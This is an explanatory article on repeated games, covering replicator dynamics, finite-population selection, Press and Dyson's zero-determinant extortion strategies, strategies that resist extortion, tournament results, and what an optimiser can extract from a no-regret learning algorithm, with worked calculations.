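# Evolutionary updating and strategic reasoning in repeated games

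## Repeated games, evolutionary updating and reasoning about an opponent

In a repeated game, the same players play many times, so each can react to what the other did before. Economists use such games to study how firms together keep prices high, and biologists use them to study how cooperation could evolve among selfish individuals. Some players keep whatever has worked well and drop the rest, without considering how the opponent thinks. This is evolutionary updating, and it includes natural selection, copying successful neighbours, and trial and error. Others reason strategically, forming a view of the opponent and choosing with its likely reaction in mind. Which kind does better when the two meet, and whether cooperation survives, depends on details that require some technical terms to describe.

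### The prisoner's dilemma and strategies that remember one round

Most of the theory uses a single game. In the prisoner's dilemma two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and each earns the following:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, call these payoffs the "conventional values". In a single round, defection scores more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), so both players defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. The payoffs also meet a second condition, that steady cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5 per round.

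In a repeated game, a player who defects now can lose the other player's cooperation later. Repetition therefore supports cooperation, but only if the players don't know when the game will end. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) recall in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* that when the number of rounds is known, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

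A strategy for the repeated game is a rule for what to do after every possible history. The number of possible histories grows quickly, so theorists often study memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. That round has four possible outcomes, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. A memory-one strategy lists the probability of cooperating next after each outcome, in that order. Always-defect is (0,0,0,0). Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is (1,0,1,0). Win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its own last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0, is (1,0,0,1). A full description also includes the opening move, which is cooperation for tit-for-tat.

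Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift differ most after a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the pair alternates retaliation until another accident ends it. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the round after the mistake, receive the low payoff of 1, and therefore both return to cooperating. The rule's weakness is that it also returns to cooperating every second round against a player who always defects. Even so, in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found the rule, which they called Pavlov, unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations.

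When both players use memory-one strategies, the probabilities of the next outcome depend only on the current one, so play is a Markov chain with four states. The long-run share of rounds in each state determines both players' average payoffs. Press and Dyson proved that against a memory-one opponent, any strategy with a longer memory leads to the same scores as some memory-one strategy. But their proof concerns one pair of players, and longer memory can matter in a population that keeps changing. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Populations with two rounds of memory reached the highest possible payoff, while those limited to one round usually got stuck below it.

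### Selection in a population

Evolutionary models of repeated games run on two time scales, as *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* describes. On the short one, individuals play repeated games with fixed strategies, and on the long one, strategies become more or less common depending on what they earned. For example, in a ten-round game, two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. When tit-for-tat plays always-defect, it earns 0 in the first round and the defector earns 5. Both then earn 1 in each of the other nine rounds, for totals of 9 and 14.

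| Total over ten rounds | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat earns | 30 | 9 |
| Always-defect earns | 14 | 10 |

The standard equation for what happens next is the replicator dynamics, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, derive for a very large population whose members meet at random:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ)

Here xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fᵢ is its expected payoff in the current population, and φ is the population's average payoff. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average. A strategy that is absent stays absent, because its growth is proportional to its share. The equation doesn't require births or deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives it from imitation, in which each player looks at one other player at random and, if that player earned more,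 copies it with a probability proportional to the difference.

Let x be the share of tit-for-tat. Its expected payoff is 30x + 9(1 − x), or 9 + 21x. Always-defect expects 14x + 10(1 − x), or 10 + 4x. The gap between them is 17x − 1, so the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17x − 1)

Tit-for-tat dies out if its share of the population is below 1/17, about 6 per cent, and takes over if its share is above that. For n rounds, the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), so it is 1/5 for four rounds and 1/197 for a hundred. Always-defect outscores tit-for-tat by five points every time they meet, but tit-for-tat still takes over once its players meet one another often enough.

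An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare mutant can displace once everybody uses it. Under John Maynard Smith's definition, strategy A is stable if, for every alternative B, either A earns more against A than B does, or the two tie there and A earns more against B than B earns against itself. In the ten-round table both strategies pass, because 30 exceeds 14 and 10 exceeds 9, but this holds only when no other strategies are available. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a whole has no evolutionarily stable strategy, and tit-for-tat shows one way stability fails. Unconditional cooperators earn the same 30 among tit-for-tat players, so they can spread by drift, and once they are common a defector can exploit them.

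Real populations are finite, and chance affects which strategies spread in them. The usual model is the Moran process, which *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes step by step. At each step, one individual chosen at random dies and a copy of another replaces it. Fitter individuals are more likely to be copied. Fitness is a constant background plus the payoff from the game, with a weight w that sets how much the game affects fitness. If mutations are rare, at most two strategies are present at once, and a mutant strategy is judged by the chance that a single mutant's descendants take over all N places. This chance is 1/N for a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage, so selection favours a mutant whose chance is higher than 1/N.

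Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, applied a process of this kind to tit-for-tat among defectors. In a population of ten with one tit-for-tat player, where payoff alone determines fitness, that player at first earns 9 per meeting while the defectors average about 10.4. But their formula gives it a 17 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 10 per cent for a neutral mutant. One or two lucky early copies are enough to reverse the disadvantage, because tit-for-tat players then gain far more from each other than the first one lost.

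Nowak and colleagues also found that when selection is weak and the population is large, selection favours a mutant if its replicator threshold is below one third. For the ten-round game, a population of four is large enough. Population size also has an upper limit for a given strength of selection, because a lone tit-for-tat player in a very large population has too little chance of overcoming its initial handicap.

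Population size and mutation also decided the outcome in Nowak's 2026 simulations. With 100 players and a mutation rate of one in ten thousand, payoffs stayed low in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma. With 1,000 players and a rate of one in a hundred, memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in every version. Nowak argues that cooperative populations usually collapse because their members drift towards excessive leniency, and that a large, varied population slows this drift. The claim that "selection favours cooperation" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the population size and how often new strategies appear.

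### Two meanings of "evolutionary"

Press and Dyson use "evolutionary" to describe a single player who adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and ignores the opponent's score and reasons. In the simplest version, the player takes small steps up its own payoff gradient, that is, in whichever direction its score rises. Press and Dyson note that Darwinian evolution in a population is not strictly "evolutionary" in this loose sense, though readers can easily miss the remark.

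The difference can reverse the result. Suppose one player always defects, its opponent always plays tit-for-tat, and the game is long. If the defector occasionally cooperates after a round of mutual defection, it earns 0 in that round instead of 1. In the next round tit-for-tat cooperates while the player defects again, so the player earns 5 instead of 1. This is a net gain of 3 points, so a player that follows the payoff gradient will move away from pure defection even if it understands nothing about its opponent. Under the replicator dynamics, however, a large population of defectors stays where it is, because a rare tit-for-tat mutant meets defectors that never reward its cooperation, and it earns 9 while the residents earn 10.

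A third model, adaptive dynamics, falls between these. Hilbe and colleagues use it to follow a nearly uniform population as it moves in the direction in which a slightly different mutant would do best against the residents. Mathematically, this is also gradient ascent, but the opponent in the formula is the resident strategy, which changes with every step. An extortionate strategy, which keeps its own surplus at a fixed multiple of its opponent's, can therefore profit against a single opponent that adapts by gradient ascent and still be unstable in a large population, where it mostly meets copies of itself.

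Conversely, Hofbauer and Sigmund note that some models of reinforcement learning by individuals behave, on average, much like the replicator equation. A reader therefore cannot tell from the mathematics alone which situation a result describes, and has to check who the opponent is and whether it changes.

### A ladder of sophistication

Players can be ranked by how much they model their opponent. The lowest rank is payoff-driven adjustment, which includes imitation, reinforcement and gradient climbing. These rules need different amounts of information, and more information does not always lead to more sensible results. Under the Brown–Nash–von Neumann rule, for example, players know every available strategy and its payoff, and switch towards those that earn more than the population average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Hofbauer and Sandholm that a strategy can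 survive under this rule even if another does better in every circumstance. Simple imitation, in its replicator form, eliminates such strategies as long as all strategies are present at the start.

At the next level of reasoning is belief learning, in which a player forms an expectation about the opponent's play and responds to it. The classic example is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950. The player counts the opponent's past moves, uses their frequencies as a forecast and chooses the best reply. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, two such players converge to equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the method fails badly. If the forecast probability of cooperation is p, defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 4p and cooperating has one of 3p, so the player defects in every round, whatever it has seen, and scores 14 over ten rounds against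 tit-for-tat.

The forecast fails to account for how the opponent reacts to the learner's moves. A belief learner that could consider the possibility that "this opponent copies my last move" would do far better. It would still be at the same level of reasoning, since it would still treat the opponent as following a fixed pattern. How well belief learning performs therefore depends heavily on which patterns the learner can consider.

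On the third rung, the player sees the opponent as a learner whose strategy will change with what it earns. The player therefore chooses moves partly for their effect on the opponent's later behaviour. Economists call this strategic teaching, and machine-learning researchers call it opponent shaping. Press and Dyson describe a player who guides an evolutionary opponent's development by rewarding it for some arbitrary habit. She has to vary her own strategy slowly, because the opponent's response only becomes visible in averages over many rounds. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, study the related problem of how a learner can align incentives with an opponent that pursues only its own payoff.

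At the highest level, the opponent also models the player. Press and Dyson say that a player has a theory of mind when it assumes that its opponent has a strategy and can change it in response. Such a player may reject a profitable but unfair arrangement in the hope that the opponent will improve it. They compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the proposer is watching and can still change her offer. If she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention, refusing leaves both worse off and doesn't change what she does. A player can therefore do worse by wrongly assuming that its opponent can adapt.

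### What a reasoner earns against tit-for-tat

In the ten-round game, a player can beat the payoffs in the table with little modelling of the opponent. Suppose the player knows that the opponent uses tit-for-tat and that there are exactly ten rounds. Defecting early earns 5 but lowers the player's total, because the opponent defects in the next round. Cooperating in that round earns 0, so the two rounds bring 5 instead of the 6 from cooperating in both. Continuing to defect earns only 1 a round. The opponent can't retaliate after the tenth round, so the best plan is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 27 + 5 = 32, while the opponent ends with 27. Defecting from the ninth round on lowers the player's total to 30.

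The replicator calculation could not have produced this plan, because it began with two strategies and the equation never adds a third. Supplying every memory-one strategy would not help either, because the four probabilities that define such a strategy don't depend on the round number. But if a mutation introduces a tit-for-tat player that defects in round ten, selection favours it at once, because it earns 32 against tit-for-tat, compared with 30 for tit-for-tat itself, and 28 against its own kind, compared with 27 for tit-for-tat. The reasoner needs no such mutation, only a correct belief about the opponent. That belief has to stay correct to the end, and an opponent who can reason the same way will defect in round ten too, which gives both players a reason to defect in round nine.

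## Proofs: extorting an opponent who adjusts only to its own score

A player gains by defecting against tit-for-tat in round ten because it knows that no round eleven will follow. Press and Dyson let the game run indefinitely and asked what one player can force by choosing four cooperation probabilities and never changing them. They proved that such a player can hold the two long-run scores to a straight-line relation whatever the opponent does. For example, it can make its surplus over the mutual-defection payoff three times the opponent's. If the opponent then raises its score by one point, the player's score rises by three.

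Press came across these strategies by accident. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an exchange on the website Edge, Press described how a computer search for stable pairs of memory-one strategies kept crashing. The crash points all lay on a plane. The program was built on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects its own score, which is false on that plane. Press took the puzzle to Dyson, who worked out the general equations within a day.

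### How one player can fix a relation between the scores

The players are X and Y. X cooperates with probabilities p₁ to p₄ after the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, in that order. Y's probabilities, q₁ to q₄, follow the same order but from Y's side, so X's CD is Y's DC. After CC, the next outcome is CC again with probability p₁q₁, CD with probability p₁(1 − q₁), and so on. Sixteen such numbers make up the transition matrix M of the Markov chain. The long-run shares of the four outcomes, v, are the ones that M leaves unchanged. X's long-run score is the dot product of v with X's payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1), and Y's is the dot product of v with (3, 5, 0, 1).

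Because M leaves v unchanged, the matrix M − I (M with 1 subtracted along the diagonal) has determinant zero, and a standard result called Cramer's rule then expresses v through smaller determinants of that matrix. Press and Dyson added its first column to its second and third, which doesn't alter those determinants. Malik (2020), in *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes out every step. For any four numbers f₁ to f₄, one for each outcome, the long-run average of f is D(f)/D(1), where D(f) is the determinant of this array and D(1) is the same with every f set to 1:

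| Last outcome | Both players | X alone | Y alone | Any payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

The second column contains no q because it adds the chances of CC and CD, which sum to the chance that X cooperates.

The two players' scores are therefore ratios of determinants with the same denominator, and any combination αs_X + βs_Y + γ is also a ratio with that denominator. A determinant is zero when two of its columns are equal. If X picks its four probabilities so that its own column equals the same combination of the payoffs for each outcome, the numerator is zero and αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0 for every possible q. This is why such strategies are called zero-determinant strategies.

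The same result follows from tracking changes in X's cooperation. Each entry in X's column is one such change, calculated as X's chance of cooperating next, minus 1 if it has just cooperated. Over a long game these changes must average zero, since X's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. If X makes each change equal to a combination of that round's payoffs, the combination must also average zero, however Y chooses its moves.

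X can use the method to fix the opponent's score. The strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) gives every opponent an average of exactly 2 points a round. Against an opponent who always defects, X cooperates in a quarter of the rounds, so the opponent averages 5/4 + 3/4 = 2. Against one who always cooperates, X cooperates in two thirds of the rounds, so the opponent again averages 2. X can choose any value from 1 to 3, but it cannot fix its own score. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, commenting in the Edge exchange, pointed out that theorists already knew about these "equalizers", although the wider class of strategies was new to them.

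### The extortionate strategy

To extort, X wants its surplus over 1 to equal χ times Y's surplus, where χ is the extortion factor. The quantity that has to average zero is then (s_X − 1) − χ(s_Y − 1). X works it out for each outcome and multiplies by a small positive number φ, chosen so that all four results are valid probabilities. For a factor of 3, φ can be at most 1/13, and Press and Dyson took half of that:

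| Last outcome | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's minus 3 × Y's | Times 1/26 | X cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After mutual cooperation, X defects about one time in seven. It sometimes lets the opponent exploit it, but it never cooperates after mutual defection. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the same construction gives tit-for-tat, which is therefore the fair member of the family.

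Suppose Y cooperates in every round. Play then moves between CC and DC, and X's probabilities put 7/11 of the rounds in CC and 4/11 in DC. Y averages 21/11, about 1.91, and X averages 41/11, about 3.73. The surpluses are 10/11 and 30/11, as intended. Solving the chain for some other opponents gives:

| Y's strategy | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
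| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Cooperate on a coin toss | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |

All five pairs lie on one line, and the last pair gives Y the highest score it can get. The line ends at the edge of the set of possible payoffs where Y cooperates in every round.

If Y always cooperates, X earns (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and Y earns (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). As χ grows, X's score approaches 13/3 while Y's falls towards 1, which Y could get by always defecting. This limits how large X can make χ, since Y needs some reason to cooperate.

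### Whether the opponent gets there

Press and Dyson's evolutionary player has to find its best reply by following increases in its own score. The worst place for it to start is pure defection, where both players earn 1. If it cooperates once after a round of mutual defection and then returns to defecting, it immediately loses 1 point. But the factor-3 extortioner cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and after each round in which the opponent exploits it, it cooperates again with probability 1/2. This brings the opponent 28/13 extra points on average, for a net gain of 15/13, while the extortioner gains 45/13. So even from pure defection, the opponent can raise its average score by occasionally cooperating.

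This covers only the start of the climb. Press and Dyson said they had no proof for the rest and relied on simulation. They fixed an extortioner with a factor of 5 and ran ten simulations that differed in how easily the opponent could change each of its four probabilities. All ten ended at the maximum score for both sides, 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the opponent, as did a much larger number that they tried but did not plot.

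Press and Dyson had conjectured that an opponent can always reach its maximum score by some path along which its score keeps rising. In *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Chen and Zinger (2014) proved the stronger result that every such path leads to the maximum, provided that the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited add up to more than twice the mutual-defection payoff and less than twice the mutual-cooperation payoff. The standard payoffs satisfy this condition, since 5 lies between 2 and 6. The extortioner therefore doesn't need to know how its opponent learns, as long as the opponent keeps improving its own score until no small change helps. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) extends the result to players who give later payoffs less weight.

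Gradient climbers can get stuck at mutual defection when the condition on payoffs fails. Mirani and McAvoy (2021) simulated such prisoner's dilemmas in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*. With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, mutual defection is nearly as good as mutual cooperation. They tested 100 zero-determinant strategies that tie the two players' scores together positively, each against climbers from 100 random starting points. Some climbers got stuck at mutual defection against every strategy, about 15 per cent on average. Press and Dyson's own formula helps explain this, because it gives a negative slope at pure defection in such a game.

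Climbers can also get stuck under the standard payoffs if the fixed player's rule is not zero-determinant. Mirani and McAvoy give the example of (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015), a rule that almost always cooperates after mutual cooperation and almost never otherwise. Repeated cooperation would earn the climber 2.57 against this rule. In 61 per cent of runs, the climber settled on repeated defection instead and earned 1.06, while the fixed player got 0.99 when it could have had 3.29. Making cooperation the opponent's best reply therefore doesn't guarantee that the opponent will end up cooperating. The exact linear relation prevents this problem under Chen and Zinger's condition, because it leaves no local maximum below the global one where the opponent could stop.

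The opponent doesn't need insight to cooperate in this way. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) attributes the cooperation to the opponent's learning rather than to rationality. This changes the old question of how cooperation emerges into the question of how one agent can control another.

### Longer memory and shorter games

Press and Dyson's result on memory implies that the opponent can't escape extortion by remembering more rounds. The extortioner's next move depends only on the last round, so any older history the opponent uses is just a source of randomness to the extortioner, and only its average affects the scores. Switching strategies quickly, even on every move, fails for a similar reason, because Press and Dyson show that the switching player does as well as some player with a fixed mixture. The economist Drew Fudenberg, in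 a remark Press passed on in the Edge exchange, found this unsurprising. Only the players' memories link the rounds of a repeated game, so a player has reason to look back only as far as its opponent does.

A short game is a better escape, because the relation between the scores holds for long-run averages. By the bookkeeping argument, X's changes in cooperation over n rounds add up to between −1 and 1. For the factor-3 strategy, the expected value of (s_X − 1) − 3(s_Y − 1) can therefore differ from zero by as much as 26/n. That is negligible after a thousand rounds, but after ten it is 2.6 points, and the relation hardly constrains the scores.

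The opponent's learning takes longer still. Press and Dyson's plotted runs cover about 2,000 small steps, each using the exact long-run payoff. A real learner would have to estimate that payoff from many rounds of play before every step, and an extortioner facing a habitual defector would earn little more than 1 per round in the meantime. The proofs describe where the process ends but don't account for what the extortioner gives up before then.

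### Refusing the offer

An opponent with a theory of mind can treat the extortioner's demand as an offer in an ultimatum game and reject it by defecting in every round.

With an extortion factor of 3, the opponent loses 10/11 of a point per round by refusing to submit, and the extortioner loses 30/11. If the extortioner then gives in and plays fairly, both get 3 points per round, which is 12/11 more for the opponent than it would get by submitting. The opponent therefore recovers its loss if the fair period lasts at least five sixths as long as the refusal did. The extortioner also has good reason to give in, because it then gets 3 points per round instead of 1.

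If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", an opponent who refuses to be extorted permanently loses 10/11 of a point each round. The extortioner gains from being unable to respond, because refusing is worthwhile only if the extortioner might change its strategy in response.

But a reasoning opponent has reason to give in only if it believes the extortioner won't change strategy. An opponent that adjusts only to its own score doesn't need this belief, because it reacts only to payoffs. A reasoning opponent sees a finite record of moves, which can't show whether the strategy will change later, and an extortioner who is willing to compromise would also like to seem immovable. Press and Dyson assume the commitment and don't model how a player could establish it. People often refuse to give in. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally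 punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found that subjects withheld full cooperation from extortioners, which hurt the extortioners more than the subjects.

If both players know about zero-determinant strategies, Press suggests a treaty in which each uses an equalizer, such as (1, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3), that sets the other's score at 3. Neither can then raise its own score by cheating. But if one player always defects, it still gets 3, while the player who honours the treaty gets 0.5. Each player therefore has to watch its own score and be ready to lower the other's in return, so the treaty, unlike extortion, doesn't work if the players leave their strategies running unattended.

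### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

Press and Dyson hold the extortioner fixed and let the opponent adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles. They looked for fixed strategies that lower an extortioner's score whenever it raises its extortion factor χ, and that make the scores independent of φ, so the extortioner can't recover the loss by adjusting φ. They call these strategies unbending. Against one, an extortioner who cares about its own payoff does best to lower χ to 1, where both sides earn 3.

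Generous zero-determinant strategies are one example. Their baseline is the cooperative payoff of 3 instead of 1, and the generous player falls further below it than the extortioner does. Suppose the generous player's shortfall is always twice the extortioner's. Each player enforces a linear relation between the two scores, so the scores must lie where the two lines cross, which gives the extortioner (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1). As χ rises, both players' scores fall.

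A less obvious example is the PSO Gambler, (1, 0.5217, 0, 0.1205), which came out of a computer search for high-scoring strategies by a method called particle swarm optimisation. No one designed it to resist extortion. Solving the chain for both gives the extortioner these scores:

| Extortion factor | Against always-cooperate | Against the generous strategy | Against the PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
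| 1 (fair) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.11 | 1.86 |

Win-stay lose-shift is a cooperative strategy that lacks this property with the standard payoffs. An extortioner that raises its factor from 3 to 5 earns 2.47 against it instead of 2.36. Chen and Fu show that win-stay lose-shift becomes unbending only when the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited add up to less than twice the mutual-defection payoff. In those games it outscores the extortioner. Akin (2013) describes a related set of "good" strategies, which give both players the cooperative payoff when both use them. If one player then switches to a strategy that pushes the other below that payoff, the switching player's payoff falls too.

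Against a factor-3 extortioner who never gives way, the generous strategy earns 1.40 and the PSO Gambler 1.30, less than the 1.91 that either would have earned by simply submitting. An unbending player comes out ahead only if the extortioner is the one who adapts. In both sets of results, the advantage goes to the player who stays fixed while the other learns, but neither set explains which player gets to stay fixed. Chen and Fu let both players adapt at different speeds. They describe an arms race in which fairness still wins as long as the resisting player remains somewhat unbending, even if it learns fast.

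An unbending strategy also doesn't always lead a learner to cooperate. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, studied learners who respond only to the other player's last move, in a version of the game where cooperating lowers the player's own score by 1 and raises the other's by 4. One of their examples is the unbending strategy (1, 3/4, 0, 5/16). Suppose a learner facing it never cooperates after a defection and adjusts how often it cooperates after cooperation. If it starts by returning cooperation more than one time in seven, its score rises as it does so more often, and it ends up playing tit-for-tat. If it starts below that, its score rises as it returns cooperation less often, and it ends up always defecting, although cooperation would give it a higher score. Against the zero-determinant kind of unbending strategy, these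 learners reach cooperation from any starting point.

### Was the result oversold?

In the Edge exchange, the writer William Poundstone summed up the paper as showing that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the early 1980s had made tit-for-tat famous, and some readers thought Press and Dyson had displaced it. The mathematician Mike Shulman disagreed. In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), he calls the discovery one of the first order and objects only to the conclusions people drew from it.

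Shulman points out that tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent. It does well in tournaments because many of its matches end with equally high scores for both players. An extortioner aims to finish ahead of its opponent and does, but often with a low score for both. Against tit-for-tat, it ends up in mutual defection. Tit-for-tat can't reason and doesn't adapt, but its rule has the same effect as a reasoning player's refusal to be extorted, and if the extortioner starts playing fairly, tit-for-tat forgives it at once.

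Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran a tournament of about 20 strategies that supports this, as Shulman reports. An extortioner with a factor of 2 won the second-highest number of matches and came second to last on points. Always-defect came first and last. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same on a larger scale, with 204 strategies:

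| Strategy | Rank by score | Score per round | Share of matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy in the tournament | 1 | 2.94 | 23% |
| PSO Gambler (one-round memory) | 4 | 2.91 | 21% |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% |
| Extortioner, factor 2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% |
| Always-defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% |

The extortioner spent 65 per cent of its rounds in mutual defection. The top strategies cooperated with one another and extorted some of the weak ones, and Knight and colleagues take this as a sign that they adjust to their opponents. Most of the top strategies remember more than one round, which can help a player tell 203 different opponents apart. But the advantage of longer memory looks small, since the PSO Gambler came fourth with a memory of one round.

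Shulman is right that extortion scores poorly against a mixed field. But these tournaments don't test Press and Dyson's main claim, because an extortioner profits by changing how its opponent plays, and tournament entrants keep the same program from one match to the next. Against a single opponent who keeps adjusting its play to raise its own score, and who has enough rounds to learn, extortion earns more than the 3 points a round from mutual cooperation. Chen and Zinger's proof removes the main doubt about this. Two extortioners get only 1 point each a round, because once both are defecting, neither will cooperate first.

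## Proofs: playing against a no-regret learning algorithm

Press and Dyson's extortioner keeps one strategy fixed while its opponent adjusts to raise its own score. Computer scientists have asked what a player can gain by changing its play as well. In their model, one player, the learner, runs a learning algorithm, and the other, the optimiser, knows the algorithm and plans its moves accordingly. The learner chooses a single action each round, such as cooperating or defecting, and has no model of how the optimiser will react. The proofs rely on guarantees about the learner's score or on broad properties of its algorithm, so each proof covers many algorithms.

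### Regret

Suppose the learner looks back after T rounds and works out what each action would have earned if it had played that action throughout, against the same moves by the optimiser. Its regret is the best of these totals minus what it actually earned:

Regret = maxᵦ Σₜ u(aₜ, b) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Here aₜ and bₜ are the optimiser's and the learner's moves in round t, u is the learner's payoff, and the maximum is over the learner's actions b. With a no-regret algorithm, this difference grows more slowly than T whatever the optimiser does, so regret per round goes to zero.

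*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why a no-regret algorithm has to randomise. If an algorithm is deterministic, as fictitious play is, an adversary can predict its next action and set the payoff of that action to 0 and of every other action to 1. The algorithm then gets 0 in every round, while at least one fixed action would have got 1 in at least half the rounds.

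The standard no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights. It plays action i with probability

yᵢ = exp(ηUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηUⱼ)

where Uᵢ is the running total that action i would have earned so far and η is the learning rate. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen η, Hartline's bound on regret per round is 2√(ln k / T) with k actions. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.02.

Multiplicative weights is a mean-based algorithm, a term from *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). If an action's total payoff so far trails another's by more than γT, a mean-based algorithm plays it with probability at most γ, where T is the number of rounds and γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. In effect, the algorithm plays the action that has earned the most since the start of the game.

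Swap regret is a stricter measure. For each action, it compares what the learner earned in the rounds where it played that action with what other actions would have earned in those rounds. A learner with no swap regret also has no ordinary regret, but a learner with no ordinary regret can still have swap regret. Most of the results below depend on this difference.

### Multiplicative weights and the replicator equation

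These results also bear on evolutionary updating, because the replicator equation is multiplicative weights in continuous time. Each round of the algorithm multiplies the weight of action i by exp(ηuᵢ), where uᵢ is that action's payoff in the round, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. When η is small, exp(ηuᵢ) is close to 1 + ηuᵢ, and the probability of action i changes by about ηyᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū is the average payoff under the current probabilities. If each round lasts η units of time and η shrinks to zero, this becomes

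dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population shares. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) derives it from the algorithm in this way.

*Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (Piliouras, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) notes that the equation itself has no regret. Dividing both sides by yᵢ shows that the logarithm of a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff advantage over the population average. Its total advantage is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of its final share to its initial share. No share can exceed 1, so a population that starts with three equally common strategies never falls more than ln 3, about 1.1, behind the best of them in total payoff, however long the game lasts. Measured in rounds of the algorithm, the limit is ln 3 divided by η.

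The replicator equation is also mean-based, since the ratio of two strategies' population shares depends exponentially on the difference between their running payoff totals. Theorems about mean-based learners therefore suggest what an outside player can do to a large population under selection. In the earlier replicator example, members of the population met one another, whereas here the optimiser's moves determine which members do well. The equation leaves out mutation and chance.

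### What the optimiser can secure

The optimiser's benchmark is the Stackelberg value, V. This is the most it can earn per round by publicly committing to a mixture of actions, to which the learner then best-responds. V is at least as high as the optimiser's payoff in any equilibrium of the one-round game.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an optimiser can earn nearly V per round against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. The optimiser plays its Stackelberg mixture every round, changed slightly so that the desired reply is strictly the learner's best. Any other reply then adds a fixed amount to the learner's regret, so the learner can choose it in only a vanishing share of rounds. The optimiser doesn't need to know which no-regret algorithm it faces.

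In a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, V is also an upper bound on what the optimiser can earn. A no-regret learner earns nearly as much as the best reply to the optimiser's average mixture. The optimiser gets the rest, which is at most what that mixture would earn against a best reply, and so at most V.

The same ceiling applies in any game if the learner has no swap regret. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, the action in each group is nearly a best reply to the optimiser's average mixture there. The optimiser could have committed to that mixture and received the same reply, so it averages at most about V in each group, and therefore overall.

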